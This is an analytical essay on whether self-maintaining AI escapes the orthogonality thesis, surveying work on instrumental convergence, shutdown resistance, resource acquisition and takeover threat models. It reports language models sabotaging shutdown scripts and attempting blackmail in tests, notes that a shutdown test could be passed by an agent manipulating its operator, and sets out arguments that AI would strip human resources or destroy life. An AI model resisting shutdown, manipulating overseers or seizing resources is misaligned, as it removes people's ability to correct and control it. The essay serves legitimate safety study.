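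Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, thinks a machine could be dangerous without being intelligent, and that this danger is nearer than the commonly feared "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever more intelligent machines until people lose control. Hossaini considers such an explosion logically possible but biologically implausible, because intelligence by itself does not motivate anything. In Hossaini's view, agency, the capacity to make independent, self-interested decisions, matters more. Only living things have shown agency so far, and they had it long before any of them were intelligent.

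Hossaini starts by contrasting viruses, which are inert outside a cell, with bacteria, which capture energy from their surroundings to maintain themselves and reproduce. This capacity is close to autopoiesis, with more emphasis on energy and reproduction. Such organisms can do difficult things without reasoning. Bees solve counting tasks with no concept of number by flying past the targets in a particular way, and slime mould has tackled a hard mathematical problem by changing shape in response to light. In 1998, researchers described a crude robot with a simple neural network that learned to avoid obstacles and identify objects. Hossaini argues that a robot like this could do widespread harm without intelligence, as smallpox and zebra mussels have done, if it could also produce its own replacements.

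This makes the colony more worrying in one way, because it could ruin the farm as weeds do, without a plan and without outwitting the farmer. But smallpox and zebra mussels evolved over a very long time, and the first machines that could build their own parts would probably be much worse at surviving in the wild. Many of them would rust. Hossaini's comparison fits better once the machines have reproduced long enough for sturdier designs to replace the weaker ones.

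Hossaini wants regulation based on these physical features and is sceptical about teaching machines morality, given that people disagree about it. The law would distinguish mechanical agency from biological agency. Engineering standards, as measurable as those for electrical safety, would limit machines' capacity to seek energy directly from their environment. Energy audits would be used to find agents that had emerged unintentionally in digital systems, and methods from epidemiology would be used to contain them. Hossaini also proposes a Search for Emergent Agency on the Internet, or SEATI, modelled on the search for radio signals from aliens. It would look for odd patterns in the flows of energy and information through the world's networks, where such agents may already exist without anyone knowing.

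These standards are attractive because an inspector can measure electricity but not a goal. However, a limit on energy-seeking alone would cover the wrong machines. It could forbid an irrigation controller with its own solar panel or a vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger, though neither makes more of itself. It might also miss a program that copied itself across other people's servers, because those servers run on mains power and an auditor would notice the program only if it used enough electricity to stand out. Hossaini treats direct energy-seeking as the same thing as autocatalysis, a process in which a system makes more of what it needs to keep itself going. A rule that covered only machines that did both would come much closer to covering the organisms Hossaini worries about.

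### Machines that do not care

Heylighen uses much of the same biology to explain why present AI is not a threat of this kind. Organisms had to compete for resources, so natural selection favoured those that took as much as they could and kept it from others. In animals that live in groups, this led to pecking orders, and in humans to struggles for wealth and status and, at worst, to wars and coups. Developers and users instead select AI for usefulness, but people assume that a machine that can talk and reason must want power too. In Heylighen's view, selection for usefulness makes AI submissive, and its typical fault is flattery, which has already done harm by confirming troubled people in their delusions.

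If this is right, a developer who made AI self-maintaining would remove Heylighen's reason for feeling safe. Self-maintenance gives a system a drive to continue, while competition between such systems favours those that keep rivals away from resources. But a newly engineered colony would have the drive without any history of competition, so it might take the farmer's fence for its metal without wishing to dominate the farmer. The more metal it needed, the less reassuring that would be.

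Harvey (2024), in the journal *Artificial Life*, blames the risks of a robot takeover entirely on human users, since "the robots could not care less". Harvey distinguishes a computational tradition in AI from a cybernetic one inspired by living things. The cybernetic tradition made deep learning possible, but researchers have nearly always framed their problems in the computational way, as building tools for humans to use, and tools have no motivations of their own.

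Knowing whom to blame does not by itself make anyone safer. A tool that cares about nothing has no concern for the people it harms, and a user can give it a terrible task or describe a good one badly. But these problems have familiar remedies, such as better instructions and limits on who may use the tool and for what. Those remedies would be much less effective against a machine with its own motivations. Harvey's reassurance therefore applies only to tools, and a self-purposing AI would not be a tool.

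In Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, Boudry argues that the fear of self-preserving AI depends on an ambiguity in the word "goal". An animal's goals persist across situations because they helped its ancestors survive and reproduce. A chess program "wants" to win only in a loose sense and only within the game, and it does not resist when someone unplugs it one move before checkmate. To keep AI a tool, Boudry proposes that designers give every AI conditional, time-limited goals that it pursues only while running, and keep it always subject to further instructions. They could also add a clause that reduces the AI's reward to zero if it resists shutdown in any way.

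For the same reason, Boudry rejects Isaac Asimov's Third Law of Robotics, which requires a robot to protect its own existence. An AI should be indifferent to being shut down by authorised people. One reader of the newsletter objected that a machine that moves around without constant supervision would have to preserve itself, because it would otherwise break. Such a machine does need to avoid hazards like ditches and cliffs. But a farmer can instruct a robot to stay out of ditches without making it value its existence for its own sake, and the instruction need not apply when the farmer wants to switch it off.

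The details of a conditional goal matter more than Boudry's short statement of it suggests. If the controller has to keep the soil moist while it is running and earns a point for every moist day, running longer earns more points, so it has a reason to stay on. If it only loses points for dry days while it is running, it loses no points by shutting down, and in a drought it might even have a reason to shut down. The penalty for resistance has a similar problem. With no successor, the controller in the example scores 0 if it accepts shutdown, so a penalty that also brings its score to 0 leaves it indifferent between accepting and resisting. It still scores 0.90 if the farmer never asks, so it has a reason to prevent the request. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a method for testing whether AI agents comply with shutdown requests, has a corresponding limitation, because an agent that manipulated its operator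 into never making the request would pass.

These problems affect particular formulas and do not rule out conditional goals altogether. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and plainly wants to eat it, but drops it when asked. The dog's preference is conditional on the request. Since the dog is also a self-maintaining system, having needs of one's own is evidently compatible with some obedience. But Thorstad's dog only had to give up a snack, while the colony would have to give up everything it has to comply with a shutdown request.

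### Whether installed goals bring the drive back

The obvious objection to all three authors is instrumental convergence, which does not depend on an installed wish to survive. In *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Chin (2026) reviews artificial tests in which some language models sabotaged shutdown scripts or tried blackmail. Chin thinks the problem goes beyond these tests, because people want an agent on a long project to persist through setbacks, and that same persistence can turn into resistance when the setback is a human trying to stop it.

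Training might even turn survival from a means into an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes how this could happen in an agent that confuses reward with value, meaning progress toward later reward. In the paper's example, a human wants the agent to shut down, so steps toward shutdown are valuable as means. The agent treats each step as a reward in itself, which gives it an incentive to stay on so that it can keep taking such steps.

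Heylighen answers the argument that almost any goal leads an agent to seek power and safety. An agent that tried to eliminate every possible obstacle would have to consider an endless list of them, including termites, hurricanes and nesting birds. It would also have to consider how its remedies interact, since replacing wood with metal keeps out termites but creates a problem with rust. No amount of computing power would be enough. This is a good argument against an AI that plans for everything, but it is weaker against one that deals with the obstacles it happens to notice, because a farmer coming to unplug it would be easy to notice.

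Boudry answers that the tests do not reveal a drive. Human Progress notes that in the blackmail experiment, the model read emails in which colleagues lamented its coming shutdown and which revealed an executive's affair, so everything pointed toward blackmail. The model continued the story as a scheming human in fiction might. Models that resist shutdown in one test also comply in another with different wording, which is not how something with a lasting wish to live would behave. A reader replied that a model doesn't need a stable drive to be averse to shutdown, and that if a model can be said to care about its task, it can also be said to care about staying on to finish it. Boudry conceded that the behaviour was worrying, and thinks today's agents are too erratic to have unrestricted access to anyone's email or bank account. But Boudry maintained that a system capable of taking over the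 world would need stable, long-term goals, and that these do not simply come with intelligence.

Boudry is probably right that they do not come with intelligence alone, but they could come with the work that people want done. A chess program can forget everything after the game, whereas an agent that runs a farm for a season needs aims that last from one day to the next and survive many interruptions. Developers could still make those aims give way to a shutdown request, as Boudry proposes. But they would have to do this through training, and a trained system does not always learn the goal its trainers intended. Existing tests do not settle whether such training would work. *ShutdownMod* covers only goals that an agent receives in its instructions, and misaligned goals acquired in training may make agents more resistant to shutdown.

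Boudry accepts that AI would be dangerous if it reproduced and competed without human control, a conclusion Boudry and Friederich had already reached in *The Selfish Machine?*. Short of that, Boudry treats resistance to shutdown as something sensible designers can avoid. Even if this is too optimistic, resistance to the farmer would be a fault in the irrigation controller, and its makers could try to train it out and still have a controller that waters fields. But if the colony's makers removed its tendency to keep itself going, they would also remove the source of its purposes.

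## Whether self-maintenance escapes the orthogonality thesis

If the enactivists are right, the colony's purpose is part of how it exists, and nobody could have given it the goal of counting sand instead. This apparent exception among self-maintaining machines could refute only some of the claims that researchers call the orthogonality thesis.

### What the thesis claims

Bostrom's version concerns which agents could exist in principle. He adds that people might still find it hard in practice to give a superintelligent agent the goal they wanted. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online encyclopedia entry, states that for almost any goal, at least one possible agent design would pursue it intelligently. Some designs may suit only a few goals. For example, one theoretical agent can care only about its sensor inputs, so it would be hard to make it want more diamonds in the world. The thesis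 still holds as long as another design could have that goal.

This version is hard to refute with a fact about one class of agents. Even if no colony could want paperclips for their own sake, a machine like the irrigation controller still could. A critic would have to show both that every highly intelligent agent must maintain itself and that no agent that maintains itself can have such a goal.

Armstrong argues in *General Purpose Intelligence* that a critic of the orthogonality thesis must believe there is some goal for which no efficient agent can exist. On this view, a human society with huge resources, a strong motive and a million years could not design such an agent, and neither training by reward nor any evolutionary pressure could produce one. Even a society that badly wanted to achieve the goal itself would fail. This is very hard to believe about making paperclips, because a rich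 country that faced destruction unless it made them would presumably make a great many.

One argument for the thesis, however, is weaker than it looks. Arbital points out that the space of possible minds is enormous, so a claim about all of them has many chances to be wrong. A sceptical reader replies in the comments that there are infinitely many whole numbers, yet none has two different prime factorisations. There could likewise be a theorem that high intelligence restricts an agent's goals, although the theorists of life have not supplied one.

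Arbital also gives a strong form of the thesis, according to which pursuing a goal intelligently is no harder than working out how to achieve it. If aliens credibly offered a million dollars for every paperclip, people would have no special difficulty planning to make lots of them, and they would remember to eat in the meantime. According to the strong form, an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could plan at least as well.

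This claim could be wrong if wanting to survive makes an agent more efficient than wanting paperclips does. In the comments on the entry, the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes one way this might happen. A powerful agent may contain many internal processes, and some may become better at multiplying themselves than at serving the agent's goal. An agent with a fixed goal would have to keep suppressing these processes, while one that only wanted to expand its own influence might be able to let them compete.

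But the strong form of the orthogonality thesis could be false without making much practical difference. In Christiano's toy model, two projects race to take over the world, and luck affects how productive each is. A 5% disadvantage in productivity lowers a project's chance of winning from 50% to about 48%. If paperclip maximizers were only 5% less efficient than survival maximizers, people would still have good reason to worry about them.

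Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, also distinguish a strong version of the thesis from a weak one, but define them differently. Their strong version is that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any goal in every environment. Their weak version is that nearly any such combination is possible in at least one environment. An AI far more powerful than everything around it can keep whatever goal it has. An AI with a few powerful neighbours will probably adjust its goals so that those neighbours treat it better. An AI among many equal rivals, where falling slightly behind is fatal, will give up nearly all of its original goal. Fierce competition is therefore a counterexample to their strong version but not to their weak one.

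The thesis matters to developers mostly as a warning. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* takes it to mean that making a system very intelligent does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. The colony does not undermine this warning. Its purpose may be guaranteed, but not by its intelligence, since a bacterium has the same purpose with hardly any intelligence.

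### What self-maintenance rules out

Self-maintenance does exclude some goals. An agent that wanted above all to stop existing would not maintain itself for long, and neither would one that put all its energy into counting sand. But defenders of the thesis already make exceptions like these. Armstrong says the thesis is false if taken literally. He excludes all goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as Bostrom's example of wanting to be stupid, and goals that are too complicated to use, such as one the agent would need twenty years to check. Also excluding goals incompatible with staying in existence would be a modest addition.

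The goals that remain are still extremely varied, because bacteria, tigers and humans all maintain themselves. Tigers do so by eating deer and occasionally people. Among humans, Armstrong's examples include religious saints, serial killers and firefighters, and he notes that great scientists have ranged from the humanitarian, like Darwin, to the vindictive, like Newton. All these people had to eat and sleep, so the need to stay alive cannot explain why some were kinder than others. Living things also do not always put their own survival first. Pacific salmon die soon after they spawn, and a honeybee usually dies after stinging a person.

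An agent can also maintain itself and use what is left over for something else. Suppose the colony collects 100 units of energy a day and needs 60 of them for repairs and spare parts. Its needs put very little constraint on how it uses the other 40, which could go into making paperclips, counting sand or watering the farmer's maize. If the colony became twice as good at collecting energy and its needs stayed the same, it would have 140 units to spare. An AI capable enough to cause a catastrophe might therefore be one whose needs constrain it least.

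The colony might even maintain itself for the sake of the paperclips, just as the people in Arbital's example keep eating so they can earn the aliens' money. It would still meet Maturana and Varela's definition of an autopoietic system, because it would regenerate its own parts and boundary.

An enactivist could answer that the desire for paperclips did not arise from the colony's self-maintenance, so it must have come from outside, and the colony is not purely self-purposing. But some goals that do little for survival, such as the human desire to collect stamps, seem to develop without anyone installing them. And if the enactivist counts every arbitrary goal as installed, self-purposing AI has no arbitrary goals by definition. Developers would then have no way of knowing whether a given self-maintaining machine was self-purposing in this strict sense.

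A better answer is that rivals would not let the colony waste 40 units a day. Miller and colleagues give an example of how competition could eliminate goals that don't help an AI compete. Every day, each AI meets another at random, and they play a game in which both do better if they cooperate. The only reliable way for an AI to show that it will cooperate is through the visible make-up of its goals. Let p be the share of its goals that it devotes to influencing other agents, and 1 − p the share left for things like paperclips. A higher p brings in more resources. If many AIs are close to running out, p will approach 1, because those with a lower p will die. The AIs could agree to cap p, but each would be tempted to cheat.

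In the long run, the survivors might all have nearly the same goals, and in that sense the orthogonality thesis would fail for them. We still couldn't infer whether those goals were good for humans. The AIs that Miller and colleagues describe become attractive allies to one another, but a person with nothing to offer them might not benefit.

The same problem would arise if, even without competition, self-maintenance gave every machine the same goal. Arbital mentions two claims that would contradict the orthogonality thesis: that any AI will eventually pursue only its own survival, and that any AI will reflect on its goals and come to value all sapient life. The second would be very good news, but the argument from self-maintenance supports only something like the first, and only for machines that maintain themselves. Christiano says most plausible failures of orthogonality would be bad news.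 He thinks there is a real chance that only some goals can remain stable in a powerful AI, and that goals friendly to humans may not be among them.

The orthogonality thesis implies that a paperclip maximizer is possible, but so is an extremely intelligent AI that cares about people. People who find the thesis alarming tend to overlook this second possibility. If self-maintenance forced every advanced AI to put its own survival first, developers could stop worrying about paperclip maximizers, but they also couldn't build an AI whose final goal was human welfare.

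### Whether a single goal would paralyse an agent

Heylighen objects to the thesis for a different reason. He argues that intelligence cannot work without values to guide it, so an agent with one rigid goal and great intelligence is unrealistic. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. The number of possible sequences of actions and events grows exponentially as an agent looks further ahead.
2. In the real world, that number quickly becomes too large for any physically possible computer to examine.
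3. An intelligent agent therefore has to ignore almost everything and attend to what is relevant.
4. Values do this filtering. They pick out what deserves attention before the agent has worked out all the consequences.
5. An agent that judged everything only by its effect on a single goal would lack these filters, so it would face the whole search again.
6. Therefore, no such agent could be very intelligent in the real world.

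Chess illustrates the first two steps. Heylighen assumes about 30 possible moves at each turn and about 60 turns in a game, which gives 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. Language allows far more. If a chatbot chose each word of a 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there would be 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible answers. Chess and language at least have fixed sets of moves and words, whereas there is no limit to what might happen next on a farm.

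Researchers call this difficulty the frame problem, because the agent seems to need a frame around its situation so that it can ignore whatever lies outside. Organisms cope with it through their vicarious selectors, so they don't have to think through everything that might matter. An animal's eyes, for example, pick out dangers and opportunities rather than recording a neutral picture of the world. Heylighen concludes that knowledge and values evolved together and that a realistic intelligence cannot separate them.

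The first three steps are convincing. The fifth is much less so, because an agent can use a single goal to decide what is relevant. Chess programs beat the best human players long ago without searching anything like 10⁸⁸ sequences. They look at promising moves and estimate how good the resulting positions are, based partly on things like piece counts and king safety. These estimates work rather like vicarious selectors, but they all serve the goal of winning. An agent may need hundreds of rough measures of what matters and still have only one final goal.

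Heylighen accepts that rules of thumb can shorten a search, but objects that most of them apply only to a particular kind of problem. Knowing how to protect a king in chess, for example, does not help anyone run a farm. This was a serious difficulty for older AI. He explains that language models avoid it because they have learned from billions of human texts which steps usually make sense in a given context, so they can go straight to a few plausible ones. Developers can then give a model one task after another, and it can apply what it has learned to each.

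By late 2026, such models could complete many assigned tasks that would take a person several hours, without being overwhelmed by the number of possibilities. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report for the evaluation organisation METR, finds that public models are rapidly getting better at work relevant to AI research and development. Heylighen accepts that computing power helps a great deal with well-structured problems such as coding, so everyday research work is a fairer test of his argument. The results there are mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of research tasks its agents could complete alone rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those that would take four to eight. The agents succeeded 79%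 of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

These agents are not pure maximizers, and Heylighen could say that they succeed because they have absorbed so many human values along with their knowledge. The evidence therefore doesn't show that a machine with a single rigid utility function would work, but it does show that an agent can pursue one assigned goal through a long series of steps without examining every possibility. That ability is enough for an agent with a dangerous goal to do harm.

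What a model learns can evidently serve bad goals as well as good ones, so the values that come with its knowledge may not stop an agent from pursuing a dangerous goal. Heylighen argues that a model asked to finish the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly condemn it, because that is what people write. But he also says developers have to train models to refuse requests for help with bombs or blackmail, and that users sometimes get around this training. If a model could not know how to make a bomb without also having decent values, nobody would need to train it to refuse.

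The frame problem gives self-purposing AI no special advantage. Heylighen thinks that language models avoid it, even though they do not maintain themselves. The colony would face it too, since the possible threats to its survival are as endless as the things that might interfere with a paperclip factory.

### Values that change with intelligence

Another possibility is the obliqueness thesis, which holds that intelligence and values influence each other without one determining the other. On this view, greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values, but different agents need not end up with the same ones. The thesis falls between Bostrom's picture of two axes at right angles, where an agent can become more intelligent without any change in its goals, and the opposite extreme, where all agents converge on the same goals as they become more intelligent.

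One reason to believe this is that learning can change the concepts an agent uses to state its goals. Miller and colleagues mention an AI that wants as many souls as possible to go to heaven and then works out that heaven does not exist. It can't carry on as before, but the discovery does not determine what it should do next. It might try to make people happy on Earth or to build something like heaven. Similarly, people who think hard about ethics may notice that two cases they had treated differently are alike in every way that seems to matter, and change their minds about one of them. The human brain also does not seem to contain a separate store of values that learning does not affect.

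A defender of orthogonality could reply that only the agent's beliefs have changed, not its final goal. This describes an irrigation controller that discovers a broken sensor well, but it poorly describes the AI that wanted to fill heaven, because that AI's old goal no longer gives it anything to aim for. Even so, such examples mainly count against the strong form of the thesis. They suggest that some goals fit more naturally with high intelligence than others, but they don't rule out a brilliant agent that wants paperclips.

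The colony's purpose might change in this way too. Unlike a bacterium, a very intelligent colony might wonder what counts as itself. If it built a perfect copy of itself on another farm and decided that the copy's survival was enough, it might let the farmer switch off the original. If it came to see the maize and the farmer as part of the system that kept it going, it might look after them. But if it decided that every machine of its design was part of itself, it would want much more land. So even a purpose as basic as survival could turn into several different ones as the colony became more intelligent, and nothing about self-maintenance makes the harmless ones more likely.

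### Whether it matters where a goal came from

The origin of a goal seems not to affect how dangerous it is, yet the attempt to escape the orthogonality thesis depends on the origin being important. Suppose two colonies behave identically, but one has its purpose because it maintains itself and the other because a programmer wrote it into its software. If both tear down the farmer's fence for its metal, the farmer's loss is the same.

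Armstrong's informal definition of a goal fits this view. He says an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If it ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, ice cream is among its goals. This definition does not refer to the agent's history, so it covers both evolved goals and goals that somebody typed in. The reasoning behind instrumental convergence does not depend on history either, since Russell's robot would have the same reason to disable its off switch wherever its wish to fetch coffee came from.

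Reserving words like "intelligence" for agents with sensible goals would not help either. Some philosophers, including Cannon, use the word more broadly, to include working out what matters. Arbital answers that a definition designed to exclude paperclip maximizers would not make an actual paperclip maximizer any less powerful. Bostrom makes a similar point with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would rather have agony next Tuesday than a slight ache next Wednesday. This preference may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning his week around it.

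The origin of a goal can still be useful evidence about what the goal is. Bostrom notes that people can sometimes predict an AI's motives from what its designers wanted, if they were competent, or from the human brain it was copied from, if the copying went well. Knowing that the colony maintains itself also gives the farmer reason to expect trouble over metal and electricity before any has started.

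An enactivist might also object that the example of the two colonies misdescribes the theory. On the enactive view, a system's purposes depend on how it works now, not on its past. A colony that engineers assembled yesterday would have its own purposes as much as one with a long history, provided that it was precarious and kept producing itself. How a system works now is a better reason than its history to care about the source of its goal, because two systems can behave alike on an ordinary day and still respond differently when somebody tries to change them. An engineer could replace the goal in the programmed colony's software without changing the rest of the machine. The self-maintaining colony may have no separate goal to replace, only the many processes that keep it running.

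That makes mistakes harder for people to correct in the self-maintaining colony, which counts against it. But the difference is smaller for AI that learns its goals in training. Engineers cannot open a language model and find its goals written on a particular line. They can retrain it, but they may not know exactly what it will learn.

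## Whether a self-maintaining AI's needs would conflict with human needs

A purpose that people cannot easily correct is less alarming if it conflicts little with their needs. Oak trees and earthworms maintain themselves without regard for the farmer, and the farm does well with both. The colony of machines might coexist with people in a similar way if its needs were limited, if it had no use for the things people need, or if it needed people to maintain itself.

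### How much a survivor wants

Organisms keep most of the things they depend on within a range. People need sugar in their blood, but too much harms them, and a lion that has just eaten will sleep near a herd of antelope. Kiefer's "paperclip stabilizer" is appealing because of this kind of limit. But keeping a store of energy within a range is different from making survival as likely as possible, and a standard calculation about gambling shows how large the difference is.

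Suppose the colony counts its stored energy in units. At each step it gains a unit with probability 0.55 or loses one with probability 0.45, and it stops for good if the store reaches zero. Let r be the chance that the store ever falls one unit below its present level. It may fall straight away, with probability 0.45. Otherwise it rises by one unit and then has to fall by one unit twice, so

r = 0.45 + 0.55r².

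The solution that applies here is r = 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. A store that starts with R units has to fall by one unit R times to run out, so the chance of it ever running out is (0.45/0.55)ᴿ.

| Reserve | Chance of ever running out |
|---|---|
| 10 units | 13% |
| 20 units | 1.8% |
| 50 units | 0.004% |

A colony that accepted a 2% risk would stop at 20 units, but one that maximised its chance of survival would never stop, because each further unit removes 18% of the remaining risk. The benefit soon becomes tiny, and the 51st unit lowers the risk by only about eight in a million. But a colony that cares only about survival has no reason to forgo even that reduction.

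The colony could reduce its risk further by improving its odds. If the chance of a gain rose from 0.55 to 0.60, the risk with 20 units in store would fall from 1.8% to 0.03%. The colony therefore has a reason to get rid of whatever causes its losses, which might include rust, hail and a farmer whose tractor damages it.

The contented colony's 20 units are enough only while the odds stay the same. If a run of cloudy years cut the chance of a gain to 0.51, it would need 98 units to keep its risk below 2%. At 0.50 or less, it would eventually run out however much it had stored, so no reserve would be enough. It would want the most in bad years, when the farmer would probably be short too.

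We can't tell from the enactivists' theory which kind of colony to expect. An adaptive system, in Di Paolo's sense, acts before it reaches the limits of survival, but the margin it keeps could be narrow or wide. An animal's body often limits that margin. A bear that kept getting fatter would eventually have trouble moving, whereas the colony could put more batteries in another shed. Even if each individual takes only a limited amount, the number of individuals can keep growing. A bacterium takes in only enough to grow and divide, but its descendants can use up all the sugar in the dish.

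### What an indifferent machine would leave alone

Even a colony with an unlimited appetite would not harm the farmer if it fed somewhere else. People sometimes hope that a very powerful AI would ignore humans because it had no interest in them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) tested this hope with a mathematical model in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*.

The model divides the universe into regions, each of which can be in various states. At every step the agent allocates its resources among the regions and acts in each one. The actions available to it in a region depend on the resources it has put there, and some actions produce new resources. The agent's score is the sum of the values it places on the regions' final states, and it chooses a plan with the highest possible score. It is indifferent to a region if it values all of that region's states equally.

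The important idea is a "cheap lunch", a series of actions in a region that may need some resources to begin with but uses none of them up permanently and produces new ones. The authors give solar panels as an example, since they take energy to make and later pay it back. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three results about an agent that could have a cheap lunch in a region:

1. If the agent is indifferent to the region, and the cheap lunch does not interfere with some best plan, then at least one best plan takes resources from the region.
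2. If those resources would also let the agent score higher elsewhere than it ever could without them, then every best plan takes resources from the region.
3. The second result still holds if the agent cares about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose there.

The Bit Universe, a toy example from the paper, illustrates this. Each region is a row of cells, and each cell contains a 0, a 1 or an X, which stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain a unit of energy, but the cell then becomes an X permanently. It can also spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Its score is the number of 1s, weighted by how much it cares about each region.

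Suppose the colony's own land is 0000 and the farmer's field is 0110, and the colony cares only about its own land. Without the field, it can score at most 2, by burning two of its own cells to switch the other two. If it burns the whole field, it can switch all four of its cells and score 4. By the third result, it would still take something from the field if the field's best and worst states differed in value by less than 2 points. Caring a great deal about the field wouldn't necessarily help either. An agent that wanted 1s there would turn the 0s into 1s or burn them, leaving at most one 0, so a farmer who liked 0110 would still be disappointed.

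Whether the colony needs the farmer's field depends partly on how much safety it seeks. If it maximises its chance of survival, more resources always raise its score, so every best plan would use the field if doing so gained more resources than it used. If it accepts a 2% risk of dying out, and 20 units of resources are enough to achieve that, having 200 makes it no better off. It then doesn't need the field if its own land supplies 20 units. But some of its best plans would use the field anyway, and its goal gives it no reason to prefer plans that don't.

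The model also counters the physicist Frank Tipler's argument that resources are so plentiful that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. An agent that can collect sunlight in the asteroid belt may still want the sunlight that falls on Earth. This depends on whether Earth's resources are worth more to the agent than the resources it would use to take them, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares think they would be. A square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on an average square metre holds about 10⁸ joules, roughly ten days' worth.

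The model implies that trade would protect people only until machines became much more powerful than humanity as a whole. Others have hoped that trade would prevent conflict, because cooperation is useful to agents with almost any goal, but an agent in the model cooperates only while it gains more by cooperating than by taking what it wants.

Because these results are theorems, the conclusion can be disputed only by questioning how well the model fits. The agent it describes finds the best possible plan, which would require near-omniscience in the real world, and can predict how other agents will react. A real colony might not find the plan that strips the farm, or might judge that the farmer would fight back too effectively. The model also places the agent outside the world it acts on, so Benson-Tilsen and Soares can represent its death only crudely, as a state of some region after which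 its actions have no effect. This fits the colony poorly, because the colony is made of the same kind of metal it collects. But a better model would probably not show the farmer to be safer, since the colony would also want metal to replace worn-out parts.

The paper suggests two ways to avoid the conflict. One is to give the agent a goal that includes the right concern for the places where people live. The other is to build an agent that does not maximise, such as one that accepts any plan that is good enough. It warns that the second may not be safe either, because one good enough plan is to build a powerful agent that does the job. For example, a colony that accepts a 2% risk could meet that target by building another colony, one less easily satisfied, to guard it.

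### A machine that needs people

The farmer's best protection might be that the colony could not survive without people. Today's AI depends on them for electricity, repairs and chips. A colony that built its own frames and solar panels might still have to buy its chips, because making them takes mines, chemical plants and a factory with extremely precise equipment. If everybody died, the colony would last only until its spare chips ran out.

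This dependence would not stop it from being self-maintaining. Every organism relies on things it does not make, and humans would soon run out of food without plants. So a machine could have purposes of its own and still have a strong reason to keep people alive. It would have less reason to care which people it kept alive or how they lived. The colony would need the workers at the chip factory but could do without the farmer. It might not treat even those workers well, just as dairy farmers depend on cows but do not let most of them live as long as they could.

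A machine that wanted to survive would also have a reason to stop depending on people. Suppose the colony has one supplier of chips, that this supplier has a 1% chance of failing permanently in any year, and that the colony cannot survive the failure. The colony's chance of losing its supply within 50 years is about 40%. If it had a second, equally reliable source that failed independently, and could always replace one while the other kept working, it would lose its supply only if both failed in the same year. The chance of that within 50 years is about 0.5%. The colony would therefore have a reason to build its own factory even if it had no hostility toward people.

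Dependence would be more stable if neither side could leave. Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, argue that growing interdependence could turn humans and AI into a single evolutionary individual, a unit that natural selection acts on as a whole. Their main precedent is the complex cell, which began when one microbe started living inside another. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes a version in which people would supply reproduction and energy, and AI would be the hub for information. The institute calls the idea speculative. Early signs of such a merger include AI's influence on whom people meet and which jobs they get, and people's reliance on AI for memory and decisions.

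For selection to act on a human and an AI as a pair, reliance would not be enough; the pair would also have to reproduce, with offspring that resembled their parents. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, thinks this would be fairly easy to arrange, because a parent's AI device could pass its algorithms to the child's device. Families whose people and devices worked well together might then have more children.

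In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) compares this route with two others. In the first, one or more lasting AI systems might manage human affairs without reproducing. They could change which people have children, but the combination of AI and people would not fully count as an individual because it would not itself reproduce. In the second, AI systems might reproduce by themselves and form partnerships with people, as some microbes do with animals. The partners' interests could then diverge, and each would need ways to police the other.

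Companies are another candidate. They compete, but they do not currently reproduce as organisms do. If a company's routines, knowledge and staff training methods were part of a portable AI system, somebody could copy the system into a new office and recruit people to work with it. Competition would favour the combinations of AI and staff that spread most reliably. Rainey expects such companies to select and keep employees according to how well they comply with the AI.

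A shared fate removes one kind of conflict, since a part that destroyed the whole would destroy itself, but it doesn't guarantee that the parts do well. The mitochondrion descends from a microbe that moved inside another. It supplies the cell with energy, but it has lost most of its genes and the nucleus has taken control. Rainey warns that humans could end up in a similar position, essential but subordinate, and that having created AI would not protect them. Hochberg is less worried. He says such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because many of the major transitions in the history of life somewhat reduced the parts' autonomy and led to more complex and stable organisms.

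If people and an AI merged into a new individual, as mitochondria and their host cells once did, that individual would have to keep people alive and having children, but its success would not depend on whether they were free or happy. It might also stop needing them. At least one microbe that lives in animals' guts has lost its mitochondria completely, after acquiring bacterial genes that do the one essential job its mitochondria had done.

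### Machinery that needs nobody

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen argue that AI would be fatal to life on Earth once it no longer needed people, even if it had begun with good intentions. They call the process substrate-needs convergence. The substrate is the material that something consists of, such as silicon and metal for a machine. Will Petillo sets out their argument in nine steps in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, which Ellen helped to edit. In simplified form, the steps are:

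1. No system can completely sense, model and control its surroundings.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself has effects that even a superintelligent AI cannot foresee.
3. Some of those effects will make some of the AI's parts favour growth more than the AI intended.
4. Selection favours such parts over parts that serve the AI's original goals.
5. Preserving the original goals against this pressure takes more control than any system can have.
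6. Over time, parts that serve their own needs most efficiently will therefore replace the rest.
7. The physical needs of silicon machines and carbon-based life are incompatible.
8. Self-sustaining machines will have a competitive advantage over living things.
9. Therefore, the AI will expand until it destroys all biological life, whatever values it started with.

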